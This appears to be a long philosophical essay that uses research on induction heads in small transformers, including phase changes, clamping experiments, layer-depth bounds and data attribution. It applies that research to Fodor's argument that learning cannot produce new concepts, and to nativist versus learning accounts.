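Their second argument doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't form a concept composed of six primitives, *pqrstu*, even if it has all six and knows how to combine them. But it can compose *pqr* and *stu*. If it names these chunks X and Y, it can express the whole concept as XY, which uses only two symbols.

After chunking, the mind can still combine only five parts at once, but it can represent concepts that used to exceed that limit. It did not have to entertain the six-part concept first, because each step used only combinations it could already form. On Fodor's account, a learner needs a hypothesis with the same content as the concept it is learning, and this mind had no such hypothesis before the chunking.

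Naming chunks lets the mind express many more concepts, but only a small share of those it couldn't express before. If concepts are strings of symbols drawn from ten primitives, there are a million six-part concepts, and at first the mind can express none of them. After it names X and Y, it can express the 7,996 that contain *pqr* or *stu*. The longest string it can express grows from five primitives to 15, and then to 75 if it names a string of five chunks. The concepts a mind can express next therefore depend heavily on which chunks it happens to have named.

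People seem to learn melodies in roughly this way. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, built a model that describes a tune with short programs, such as "go up three steps from D" for D E F G, and stores the useful ones. Later tunes that use a stored program are then shorter to describe and easier to work out. In an online experiment, participants' recall errors tended to simplify the tunes, and they responded more slowly at points where the model started a new program. The model also predicted their choices better than one that stored only verbatim chunks. However, the model penalizes longer descriptions without setting a maximum length. The results therefore support the idea that learning lets people represent some structures with less memory, but not that it lets them represent structures they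 previously couldn't.

### Possession by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi also reject the assumption that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. They measure possession in bits:

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c)-R(c)$$

$T(c)$ is the total information needed to specify the concept $c$, and $R(c)$ is how much of that information the learner must get from its surroundings to select $c$.

Their illustration uses word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. Every version has a keyboard, so they all have the same expressive range. Some also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the book, and the user has to press them in the right order.

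| Word processor | Information the user must supply | Share of the text possessed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 bits | almost none |
| A button for each sentence | about 52,400 bits | 91% |
| A button for each chapter | 57 bits | 99.99% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost all |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94% for the sentence buttons, but the first figure comes from a natural logarithm, so it is in nats, not bits. Correcting this doesn't affect their point.

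On this measure, even what Fodor dismissed as belief fixation can be a way of acquiring a concept. Picking out a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits. If evidence raises its probability to one half, picking it out takes one bit. The learner has the same range of hypotheses as before, but now possesses this one to a greater degree.

The measure can also express the difference between one-layer and two-layer transformers, which was hard to explain on the selection view. $R$ for the induction circuit is infinite in an ordinary one-layer model, because no amount of text would produce the circuit, but it is finite in an untrained two-layer model, and training reduces it. However, nobody has measured $T$ or $R$ for a circuit. The measure also oddly implies that someone thinking about carburetors possesses the concept CARBURETOR completely, because she needs no further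 information to select it, and possesses it slightly less when she thinks about something else. This blurs Aristotle's distinction between having learned grammar and using it.

### Packing two tokens into one position

Rule and Piantadosi don't discuss induction heads, so applying their account to transformers goes beyond what they claim. The obvious candidate for a chunk is the output of the previous-token head. In the sequence A B C A, this head adds a record of the first A to position 2, which already holds B, so the next layer can treat the two as a unit.

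In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention model, followed by a small classifier, on prompts with four item-label pairs and a new item to label. The labels depended on which of three tasks the prompt used, so the model had to work out the task from the pairs. At first it ignored the pairs and got 30–40% right. Accuracy rose to about 75% when it began to use the pairs' labels but not their items, and to 100% when its first layer started to combine each item with its label.

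An attention head's match score compares the contents of only two positions, a limit that learning does not change. Induction depends on three tokens: the current A, the earlier A and the B after it. One comparison can cover all three only if one position holds information about two of them.

With more layers, transformers can build chunks out of chunks. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained models on a task that repeats the induction step. In b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last a was previously followed by b, and the b before that one was followed by c, so the answer after two hops is c. Four-layer models managed four hops, five-layer models eight, and six-layer models 16. If every position stores where two hops lead, the next layer can combine two of these results into four hops. The attention patterns in the trained models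 closely matched such intermediate steps.

### What a single layer would need

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model can do induction on every text of length $n$ only if its size grows in proportion to $n$. They measure size by multiplying the number of heads $h$, the length of the model's vectors $m$ and the number of bits $p$ in each number. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and a number of bits that grows with $\log n$. They call the difference exponential, since $n$ is exponentially larger than $\log n$. The one-layer bound could also be met with more heads or more bits, although others have described it as a requirement for wider vectors.

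The proof splits the text between two people. Suppose it alternates between markers and bits and ends with a question mark:

$$e_1,\ f_1,\ e_2,\ f_2,\ \dots,\ e_k,\ f_k,\ ?$$

Each $f$ is a bit, either 0 or 1. One of the markers is also a question mark, and the rest are 0. The correct prediction at the end is the bit after the earlier question mark. Alice knows all the bits, and Bob knows where the earlier question mark is.

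In a one-layer model, a head scores each token independently of its neighbours, so Alice can work out what her bits contribute to the final position without knowing where the question mark is. She sends a summary for each head, about $hmp$ bits in total, to Bob, who adds his own tokens' contribution to get the model's answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long, which is about half the length of the text. Therefore $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The argument fails if there is a previous-token head, because the key at each bit then depends on Bob's marker.

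*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) explains the product as the number of bits that one attention layer can deliver to a single position. Sanford and colleagues point out that if a one-layer model's vectors are as long as the text, it can gather the whole text at one position and compute any function of it there. This holds at least in their idealised setting, where the computation at each position can be arbitrarily complex. Such a model would give the same answers as an induction circuit without containing an induction head. So one layer can express induction in principle, but on long texts it can't do so with a product that is ample for two layers.

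But the theorem doesn't explain why real one-layer models fail. In the two-layer models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, each layer has eight heads that pass on 96 numbers each, or 12,288 bits in total at 16 bits per number. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the proof requires no more than about 1,000 bits. One-layer models without feed-forward networks fail at this scale because a first-layer head's attention to a token can't depend on the token before it. The theorem shows that a larger single layer would also fail once texts got long enough.

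### Does training ease a limit?

The comparison with chunking depends on whether a transformer can represent more with the same resources after training. Training doesn't add layers or lengthen the vectors, but the mind in the chunking example didn't gain a sixth slot either, so the fixed resources alone don't undermine the comparison.

In one respect, learning does extend what a transformer can express. While the first layer spreads its attention evenly, the second layer cannot produce reliable induction on long texts, whatever its own weights. Once a first-layer head attends to the previous token, many second-layer weights would produce it. Learning has then expanded what the second layer could compute given the first, although the range of functions the whole network could compute has not changed. Likewise, everything the five-symbol mind could eventually express through chunking was fixed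 from the start, and its gain was relative to the chunks it had at the time.

The comparison fits the circuit's formation less well. Rule and Piantadosi treat chunking as a discrete event, after which the mind can use the new symbol. In the simplified model from *Birth of a Transformer*, the second layer began learning to match tokens before the first layer's attention had sharpened, so the chunk and its use developed together.

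The five-symbol mind names particular chunks and keeps them, but the transformer also learns a way of chunking, which the mind had from the start. The transformer's previous-token head pairs any two neighbouring tokens, and does so again for every text.

Chunking usually saves memory as well. *Path-dependent program induction* treats this as one of its main benefits, and *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (2026) contrasts a system that replaces a long list of primitives with a few named composites with language models, which keep every token and spend computation comparing them all. The previous-token head saves the network from having to do everything in one very large layer, but it only adds a record to position 2, so the network still has to keep the whole text.

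If having too few weights delayed the circuit, larger models should form it sooner. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size didn't help to predict when induction heads form in models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights. All the models had the two layers that the circuit needs, so the finding is not evidence against a limit on depth. It does suggest that, once a model is deep enough, the timing depends on the training data and schedule rather than on the model's size.

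### Fodor on practical limits

Fodor anticipated part of this argument in 1975. He accepted that a mind with more memory or time might express more, and even that learning a natural language could help in much the way chunking does. But he thought practical limits were theoretically uninteresting, and he framed his argument around minds with unlimited resources. He had a reason to idealise, since one of his main arguments for a language of thought is that people can in principle think infinitely many thoughts, although nobody lives long enough to do it.

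Rule and Piantadosi reply that Fodor idealised the mind's resources but not its primitives. A mind with unlimited resources and universal primitives has no expressive power left to gain, so there is no point in asking whether learning adds any. Fodor's question is interesting only for a mind with unlimited resources but limited primitives, and they think people have limited resources but universal primitives.

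A defender of Fodor could welcome the first half of this reply, since Fodor also held that learning never adds expressive power. Rule and Piantadosi concede that universality doesn't refute any particular premise of his. But it makes his conclusion less informative, because every universal system, including a row of black and white squares, has the same expressive power. We therefore can't use expressive power to determine which concepts are built into people.

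For transformers, ignoring practical limits undermines the best evidence for the selection view, which is that ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and two-layer models do. With vectors of unlimited size and arbitrary computation at each position, a one-layer model could produce the same outputs as a two-layer model. Defenders of the selection view therefore need limits on size to explain why depth matters. They can still argue that the architecture sets those limits and training doesn't change them, but they can't also dismiss the limits as uninteresting when asked how much a network has learned to do within them.

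## Whether the change is really sudden, and whether that matters

The abruptness of the phase change suggests an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of content or a view about expressive range. If training only refined an ability the network already had, the improvement would be gradual, like a typist getting faster. Olsson and colleagues found a jump instead, so the network must have gained something it didn't have before.

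Olsson and colleagues trained each small model for about 10,000 steps, and the jump took up about 2,500 of them. Each step moved the weights only a little, and no single step separates a network without induction heads from one with them. The change is "sudden" in the sense that the network improved much faster during this stretch than just before or after it.

Refinement can also be sudden in some machines. Suppose the owner of the programmable calculator enters the loan program one keystroke at a time. The calculator can't work out any payments until the last keystroke, and then it can work out all of them. Yet the program consists entirely of operations that the calculator already had. An ability can appear all at once because it depends on several parts and doesn't work until all of them are in place.

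### A product of three parts

A small model shows how this could happen under gradient descent, which has no last keystroke. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its effect on the predictions is the product $abc$. Strengthening one part helps only as much as the other two already work, so each part grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=ac,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=ab$$

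If all three start at 0.1, they stay equal, and each has the strength $1/(10-t)$ at time $t$.

| Time | Strength of each part | Effect of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1 |

By time 5 every part has doubled in strength, but the effect is still below 1% of its final size. Most of the rise comes between times 8 and 9. Someone who measured only the effect would see a long flat stretch and then a jump, although the same three equations hold throughout.

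The formula gives an infinite strength at time 10, but real training levels off because there is less to gain as the predictions approach the right answer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the model that includes this levelling off, with a loss equal to half the squared difference between the product and its target. With a target of 1, the growth rate of $a$ becomes $bc(1-abc)$. The effect takes about 8 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2 more to reach 0.9, then slowly approaches 1.

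If $b$ and $c$ are held at 1 from the start in the model, $a$ grows at the rate $1-a$, which is fastest at the beginning and slows steadily, so the flat stretch disappears. A similar experiment could be run on a real network. If its jump comes from parts that depend on each other, supplying some of the parts ready-made should make the jump shorter, and supplying all but one should remove it.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

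Singh and colleagues ran this experiment on two-layer attention-only transformers, using handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each training sequence contained two characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The researchers assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so memorising which label went with which character did not help.

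The models first reached 50% accuracy and stayed there. Guessing among all five labels would have given 20%, so they had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The models did well on 100 kinds of character they had not trained on, so they had learned a general way of matching.

To study what happens during the jump, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they held chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the rest of the network learn. They did this in a network with a single induction head, which is enough to produce a jump.

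| What they fixed | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Flat stretch, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The first layer's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer's work and matching | Short flat stretch, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
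| The first layer's work and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth curve |
| The first layer's work and matching | Copying | A smooth curve with no jump |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump. One in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward. The second matches the induction head's query to the right key. The third copies the label that the head attends to into the output. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

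Changes to the data supported this division. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network.

Clamping gives the network a perfect component from the first step, which ordinary training never does. It therefore shows that copying can develop smoothly when the other parts are ready, and that matching can develop almost smoothly, but not that the parts grow at a steady pace in an ordinary run. In the toy model their growth accelerates, with each part taking five units of time to double and then growing fivefold in the next four. This acceleration comes from the parts reinforcing each other, so it doesn't support the argument that something must have appeared from nowhere.

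### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the equations for a simplified two-layer transformer with one head in each layer. The model again had to read a list of labeled items and then give the label of one of them. It has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the item and label vectors, or 114,688 weights if $D$ is 64.

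They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights at every point in training, however large $D$ is. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero, that each step averages over all possible data, and that the data favour no particular direction in the vector space. When they trained the model by ordinary gradient descent on random samples, the weights had the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 numbers ended up large.

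Those three correspond closely to the subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found. One controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, another how strongly the final item attends to the matching item's label, and the third how strongly the model outputs the label it retrieves. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

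In the toy model, parts with a strength of exactly zero would never grow. Muşat and colleagues start all three numbers at zero, but the numbers still grow because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly and so already picks up a little of the right label, as in *Birth of a Transformer*. With $N$ pairs in the list, this amount is proportional to $1/N$. The number that controls the output grows first, in a time proportional to $N$.

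The matching number has a weaker signal because it depends on both the trace of the right label and the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer passes to its label. The signal is proportional to $1/N^2$, so learning the matching number takes time proportional to $N^2$. The first layer's attention to the previous position develops last, and it grows quickly because the other two parts already make it useful. *Birth of a Transformer* reported that the parts are learned in the same order.

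Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take roughly four times as long to form. The proof assumes that only the three numbers can change, that the vectors for items, labels and positions are all at right angles to one another, and that the question is always about the last pair. Muşat and colleagues count the head as formed when all three numbers have passed 0.5. The curves are continuous, so the moment of formation depends on the threshold the researchers choose.

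### What happens before the jump

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) examined what a network does during the flat stretch before a jump, when it can appear to be learning nothing. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Every sequence came from a new chain with two or three symbols, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

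Suppose half the symbols in a sequence of A's and B's are B's, but B has followed A only twice out of eight times. A model that counts symbols will predict B after A with a probability of about 0.5. A better estimate uses only the symbols that followed A, and adding one to each count to allow for the small sample gives $(2+1)/(8+2)=0.3$. Computing this takes an induction head that attends to every symbol that has followed the current one, not just one of them.

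The two-layer transformers began by giving every symbol the same probability. They soon learned to count symbols, improved very little for a long time, and then quickly switched to counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. One-layer transformers never made the switch.

Counting symbols appears to have delayed the networks in learning the better method. When Edelman and colleagues used chains in which the overall symbol frequencies gave no useful information, the networks learned the better method faster and without the long flat stretch. So part of the contrast between slow and sudden learning comes from the simpler method the networks already had.

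The first layer was also changing before the loss dropped for the second time. It came to favour positions an odd number of steps back, such as one, three and five, although only the position one step back is useful. Edelman and colleagues had derived this pattern from the equations of a simplified model before they found it in transformers. It is a sign that the circuit was already partly formed while the loss was almost flat.

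Minegishi and colleagues studied a model that first ignored the example pairs, then used only their labels, and finally combined each item with its label. Accuracy rose in clear steps with one head per layer but much more smoothly with two, because one head could use a simple method while the other developed the full one. Measurements of attention inside the two-head model still shifted sharply.

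This is a problem for anyone who uses suddenness to decide whether an ability is new. By that standard, the one-head model gained a new ability and the two-head model only refined an old one, even though both ended up with a circuit that combines items with labels.

Evidence from language models is similar. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) traces the induction circuit to two successive stages of training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to forming induction heads. The heads' scores jumped, but the most helpful pieces were spread evenly over the whole of training. Helpful text from before or after the jump could replace helpful text from within it, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in that window. Nothing special in the text at that moment set off the jump. The paper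 describes a steady accumulation that leads to a sharp change once it passes a threshold.

### What the choice of measure adds

Edelman and colleagues also cite a warning by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that changes in neural networks can look discontinuous by one measure and continuous by another. For example, a hypothetical model has to choose among 1,001 tokens. One wrong token has a fixed score of 5, and the other 999 have a score of 0. The right token's score starts at −1 and rises by 1 every thousand steps.

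| Step | Score of the right token | Its rank | Is the top choice right? | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1,001st | no | 0.03% | 8.05 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2nd | no | 0.2% | 6.05 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 2nd | no | 4.5% | 3.09 |
| 7,000 | 6 | 1st | yes | 26% | 1.35 |
| 9,000 | 8 | 1st | yes | 72% | 0.33 |

The score rises at a constant rate, but the rank improves by 999 places just after step 1,000, and the top choice becomes correct just after step 6,000. Most of the rise in probability comes after step 6,000, while the loss falls steadily for most of training. Researchers who each plotted a different column would disagree about when the ability appeared and how suddenly. These differences partly average out over many tokens, because different tokens overtake their rivals at different times.

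Measures can hide a stage as well as exaggerate one. Minegishi and colleagues calculated the accuracy their model could reach using only the labels in the prompt, in a version of the task with two possible rules. The model has narrowed the answer to two labels, and it can rule out the wrong one if that label appears among the four examples. With $K$ possible labels, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess. That gives an accuracy of 79% with 8 labels, 56% with 32 and 52% with 128, compared with 50% for pure guessing. Trained models matched the predictions for 8 and 32 labels. A model might form the same circuit in each case, but with 128 labels the circuit would be hard to detect from accuracy.

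The choice of measure can't fully explain the phase change, though. In the invented example, the loss falls at an almost constant rate while the token is improbable. In real transformers, however, Olsson and colleagues saw the loss fall faster during the phase change and the attention patterns change sharply. In the clamping experiments, the jump became shorter or disappeared as the researchers supplied more of the circuit, even though the measure stayed the same. The parts' dependence on each other explains that result.

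Researchers also need to specify which change they mean. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* distinguishes the induction circuit from the attention sink, the tendency of some heads to attend to the start of the text. In two models trained on the same text, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. The sink was halfway developed only after 264 billion tokens in one model, an ordinary transformer, and 419 billion in the other, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The sink developed sharply in the first model and gradually in the second, but it developed in both, so it would be strange to conclude that only the first had gained something new.

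### Fast learning as evidence for innate concepts

Nativists have used speed to argue for the opposite conclusion, that a sudden gain is a sign of something already present. According to Science and Revolution's *chomsky says that concepts such as book and carburetor are innate* (2018), the linguist Noam Chomsky holds that young children pick up words too quickly to be learning what they mean. He concludes that the concepts must already be in the child's mind, and that the child only has to find out which sound goes with each one.

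The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli Palmarini, who organised a 1975 debate between Chomsky and the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, sides with Fodor on concepts. In *Reflections on Piaget* (2019), he writes that evidence can "activate" primitive concepts but not "engender" them. Piaget thought that children build their abilities in a fixed sequence of stages, each including the abilities of the one before. He therefore expected development to take a long time, whereas those who believed in innate concepts could explain quick results.

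Piattelli Palmarini also describes a biological case in which a sudden change reveals something already present. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly embryos to ether, and some of them developed a second pair of wings. He bred from the flies that responded, and after about 20 generations some flies grew the extra wings without any ether. Piattelli Palmarini explains that the flies already had the genetic variation, but normal development masked it until the shock. He contrasts this with the Baldwin effect, a proposed process in which animals first learn a useful behaviour and later generations gradually acquire new mutations that make it innate.

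He draws this contrast to make a point about the evolution of language, not the speed of learning. But it shows why a jump can't settle whether a capacity is new. In his two cases, the sudden change brings out something hidden and the slow one produces something new, the reverse of what we would expect if suddenness were a sign of novelty.

The nativist argument also has a weakness, because a quick first response may need very little understanding. *Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2011) describes a study in which a teacher introduced young children to "chromium" as a colour word. She asked each child to fetch one of two trays that differed only in colour, "the chromium tray, not the red one". Every child brought the right tray. But a child who knew only the word "red" could have done the same, so the researchers tested the children's understanding of "chromium" a week later and their use of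 it several weeks after that. Rule and Piantadosi point out that children take many years to master colour terms. How quickly a child acquires a colour word therefore depends on whether one measures the first correct response or full command of the word, much as the step at which a network "gets" a token depends on the measure.

Chomsky's case also depends on how little evidence children have. He argues that people know far more about concepts such as CARBURETOR than they could have learned from experience. If a child really gets a concept from one or two examples, most of the information must come from somewhere else. By contrast, the models that Olsson and colleagues studied had processed roughly 2.5 billion tokens before induction heads began to form, and text from any part of training can help the heads to form. The heads then form quickly, but only after the network has received a great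 deal of evidence, so the nativist can't cite them as an example of learning from almost nothing.

Piattelli Palmarini also objects that a child who learned only by small improvements, like a climber who always goes uphill, could get stuck on a low peak. A model that stays at 50% for a long time looks stuck in this way, and its escape could suggest that something other than small improvements got it out. Singh and colleagues suggest instead that the model is near a saddle point, where the ground is nearly flat but a way forward remains. In the toy model, each part grows at a rate of 0.01 at the start and 1 at time 9, so the slope is a hundred times weaker at the start, but gradient descent can still follow it.

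### What the speed of a change can show

When performance stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, that is some evidence that the ability has several parts which are of little use separately. The evidence is weak by itself, since the choice of measure can make a single steady process look like a jump. It becomes much stronger if the jump shrinks when researchers supply the parts one at a time, as happened with the induction circuit. This rules out one explanation of the phase change, that training only strengthens something that already worked, because before the change the network had no working combination of previous-token attention, matching and copying.

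That still leaves open whether the combination is new in the sense that concerned Fodor. The calculator's loan program also needs all its parts, and it adds no new primitives. How quickly the parts came together doesn't show whether any of them represents something the system could not represent before.

Researchers can also partly control the pace. *Patterning* (2026) reports that induction heads formed earlier and more strongly when certain tokens counted for more in the loss, and hardly formed when those tokens counted for less. If the speed of formation measured how new a capacity was, changing the weight of those tokens would change how new the same circuit was.

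Slow changes can produce new abilities too. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, argues that children go through episodes of qualitative change that leave them with more powerful systems of representation. She judges such a change by what the child can represent afterwards, not by how long it took. Her best-known example is the concept of natural number, which children take years to acquire.

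## Whether training selects, triggers or builds the circuit

The clamping experiments identified the parts of the induction circuit and showed that the jump comes from their dependence on each other. They don't show how training produces the parts. Training could select the circuit, if the random starting weights already contain rough versions of it and the updates strengthen the best one. It could trigger the circuit, as water makes a seed sprout without determining the shape of its leaves. Or it could build the circuit, if each part forms because it helps predict repeated tokens in the training text.

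Experiments can test the claim that training selects the circuit if selection means something like the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. On this hypothesis, a large network with random weights contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task by itself about as well as the whole network does. If selection only meant picking from the weight settings that an architecture allows, the claim would be true of every trained network and would predict nothing in particular.

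| Hypothesis | What the untrained network contains | What the text does | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Rough versions of the circuit, some better than others | Strengthens the best one | The starting weights reveal in advance which heads will form the circuit |
| Triggering | A fixed course of development | Sets it off | The patterns in the text make little difference to whether the circuit forms |
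| Building | Heads that could take on many roles | Rewards whatever improves prediction | The circuit forms only if copying predicts the text well |

Training could select, trigger and build the circuit in any combination within the same run. For example, the training text might be evidence that copying works, while the starting weights determine which heads do the copying.

### Doorknobs and pickles

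For Fodor, an experience teaches someone a concept only if it supports the concept's content. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of a person who acquires the concept SATURN on first seeing a swan. The swan causes the person to have the concept but is no evidence about Saturn, so Fodor would not count this as learning. In 1981 he described triggering as a causal process that involves no reasoning. On his account, the concept is already latent in the mind, and the right experience makes it available.

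Stainton and Viger (2000), in a review of Fodor's book *Concepts*, describe a puzzle he saw for the view that experience only triggers concepts. People usually get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs, not from dill pickles. This is easy to explain if experience is evidence, because pickles are no evidence about doorknobs. But if experience only triggers the concept, pickles could have done so just as well, and the match between doorknobs and DOORKNOB looks like a coincidence.

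The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with Fodor that people rarely acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but concludes in *Fodor's nativism* that many concepts are not triggered. He argues that the experience leading to a concept "is not arbitrary" and that the mind processes it.

But learning requires more than a match between experience and concept. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, imagines a toddler who bumps her head on a bunk bed, feels the bump and so acquires the concept BUMP. In a second case, the blow jiggles her brain in a way that happens to produce the concept BUMP. The cause and the concept are the same in both cases, but the concept is based on her experience only in the first.

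Antony denies that even the first toddler reasons her way to the concept BUMP, because to infer it from her experience she would already have to represent the experience as a bump. Fodor recognised only two kinds of process, reasoning and brute causation. Antony adds a third, which she calls "intelligible-causal".

Gradient descent seems to fall in this gap. Each update depends on how the weights affected the prediction, so when a pair of tokens repeats, the update strengthens the weights that match tokens, because matching would have helped to predict the repeat.

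The philosopher Dupre distinguishes innate from learned traits without mentioning reasoning. He counts a trait as innate if the environment acts purely as a cause of its development, even if the trait appears long after birth. He doesn't count traits that develop by reproducing patterns in the environment inside the organism. An induction circuit doesn't reproduce a particular pattern from the training text, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but it does reflect the general pattern that whatever followed a token last time is likely to follow it again. On Dupre's test, the circuit is learned if it forms because the text has that regularity. Researchers can check this by changing the text.

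### When the circuit forms

Some of the evidence looks at first like a biological timetable. Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict how many tokens a model processes before induction heads start to form, using only two settings of the training run:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the number of passages in each update, $C$ is the length of a passage in tokens, and $T$ is a constant, about 574,000. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the start at about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 512 such passages, it gives about 407 million tokens but only 780 updates. Larger updates therefore reduce the number of updates needed but increase the total amount of text needed.

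The predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.986, although the formula leaves out model size. When the researchers repeated six of the training setups from different random starting weights, the heads began to form at nearly the same point.

A learner that needs a certain amount of evidence would produce a law of this kind, and the formula's two settings determine how much evidence each update contains. Aoyama and colleagues interpret the formula as a count of updates, weighted by the amount of text in each one. Someone who favours triggering could also see a developmental clock here that runs at the same rate in small and large networks.

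The formula is harder to reconcile with selection. The circuit doesn't form sooner in larger networks, but if training selected it, we would expect it to, because larger networks have many more pairs of heads and so a better chance that one pair starts out close to a working circuit. However, even the smallest of these models had eight heads in each layer, which may be enough that extra candidates hardly help.

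### Which texts produce the circuit

Aoyama and colleagues also tested triggering more directly by varying two properties of the training text, frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often a token A appears again after an earlier A that was followed by a different token B, as in A B … A. Reliability is how often B then follows. They trained 60 small models on text they generated from the statistics of real English, and each model's text had a different combination of the two properties.

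Induction heads formed only when the combination was high enough. The boundary that the researchers fitted to their results is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The reliability of copying mattered more than twice as much as the frequency of opportunities to copy. If one token in ten gives such an opportunity, copying has to be right about 37% of the time, and if only one in a hundred does, about 89% of the time.

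Induction heads formed with one training text but not with another that had the same number of repeated pairs. In the first text, 10% of tokens gave an opportunity to copy, meaning the token had appeared earlier followed by some token B, and B followed again 90% of the time. In the second, 90% of tokens gave an opportunity, but B followed only 10% of the time. Repeated pairs made up 9% of tokens in both texts, so the amount of exposure to them alone doesn't explain the difference.

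If repeated pairs simply triggered the circuit, the two texts should have had the same effect. They differ in whether copying is usually right, which is what a learner would need evidence about. Fodor's defender could say that the trigger is a text in which copying usually works. But that raises the doorknob puzzle again, because it doesn't explain why the condition that triggers the circuit is also the one that makes it useful.

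Another of their experiments is hard to explain under any of the hypotheses. They generated text from artificial languages in which the probability of the next token did not depend on the current one, then added repeated pairs, with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Copying would have predicted this text well, and the architecture allowed it, yet no head reached a high prefix-matching score. The same repetition produced induction heads in languages where neighbouring tokens were related.

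Aoyama and colleagues suspect that a model has little reason to use earlier tokens when the current token gives no information about the next one. If so, a reward for copying is not enough, and the network first has to learn some simpler dependence between neighbouring tokens. The failure may be partial, because other measures did show some copying in these models.

### What individual texts contribute

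The data experiments changed the training text as a whole. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead estimated how much single texts contribute to the formation of induction heads, and tested those estimates by retraining models with 14 to 160 million weights on altered data. Removing the most helpful texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had no such effect.

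The texts that helped induction heads most included XML files, computer code, mathematical documents in LaTeX, rows from a database and a meaningless string that repeated the letters "Aczg". They have no subject in common, but all of them are repetitive. Texts that helped one induction head also helped the others, and they had about a tenth of the effect on other kinds of head.

The gibberish is excellent evidence for the rule that the circuit follows, even though it can look like support for triggering because nobody could learn anything about the world from "Aczg". Just as people in Fodor's example get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs, the network got its copying circuit mostly from repetitive texts.

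How the runs ended is a better argument for triggering or selection. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed helpful texts or repeated them, and masking a random 95% of the texts didn't stop the heads from developing. The text seems to affect how fast the heads develop but not the end result.

However, the random 5% that still counted had the same mix of texts as the rest, and almost any ordinary text repeats some pairs of tokens. The circuit doesn't depend on any particular texts because so many of them help train it. But when Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying, their model mostly didn't learn to copy.

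The attribution method measures only a text's direct effect on the weights of one head, so it leaves out indirect effects, such as an improvement in the previous-token head that the induction head relies on.

### Which heads end up in the circuit

The selection hypothesis does better at explaining which heads form the circuit. Singh and colleagues examined this in 2024 with the two-layer networks from their clamping experiments, which have eight heads in each layer. Normally, several second-layer heads became induction heads. The researchers then trained the network eight more times from the same starting weights, each time keeping a different second-layer head on and the other seven switched off throughout.

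Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, but at different times, and all took longer than the full network. The head that learned fastest alone also became the first and strongest induction head in the full network. Singh and colleagues compare this to a race and to the lottery ticket hypothesis. On that reading, the starting weights gave one head an advantage and training extended it.

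But the order did not hold for the other heads. The head that came second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone, perhaps because the leading head's progress helped it in the full network. All eight heads eventually learned the task when trained alone, so the fastest one was closer to learning it but doesn't stand out as having already contained the solution.

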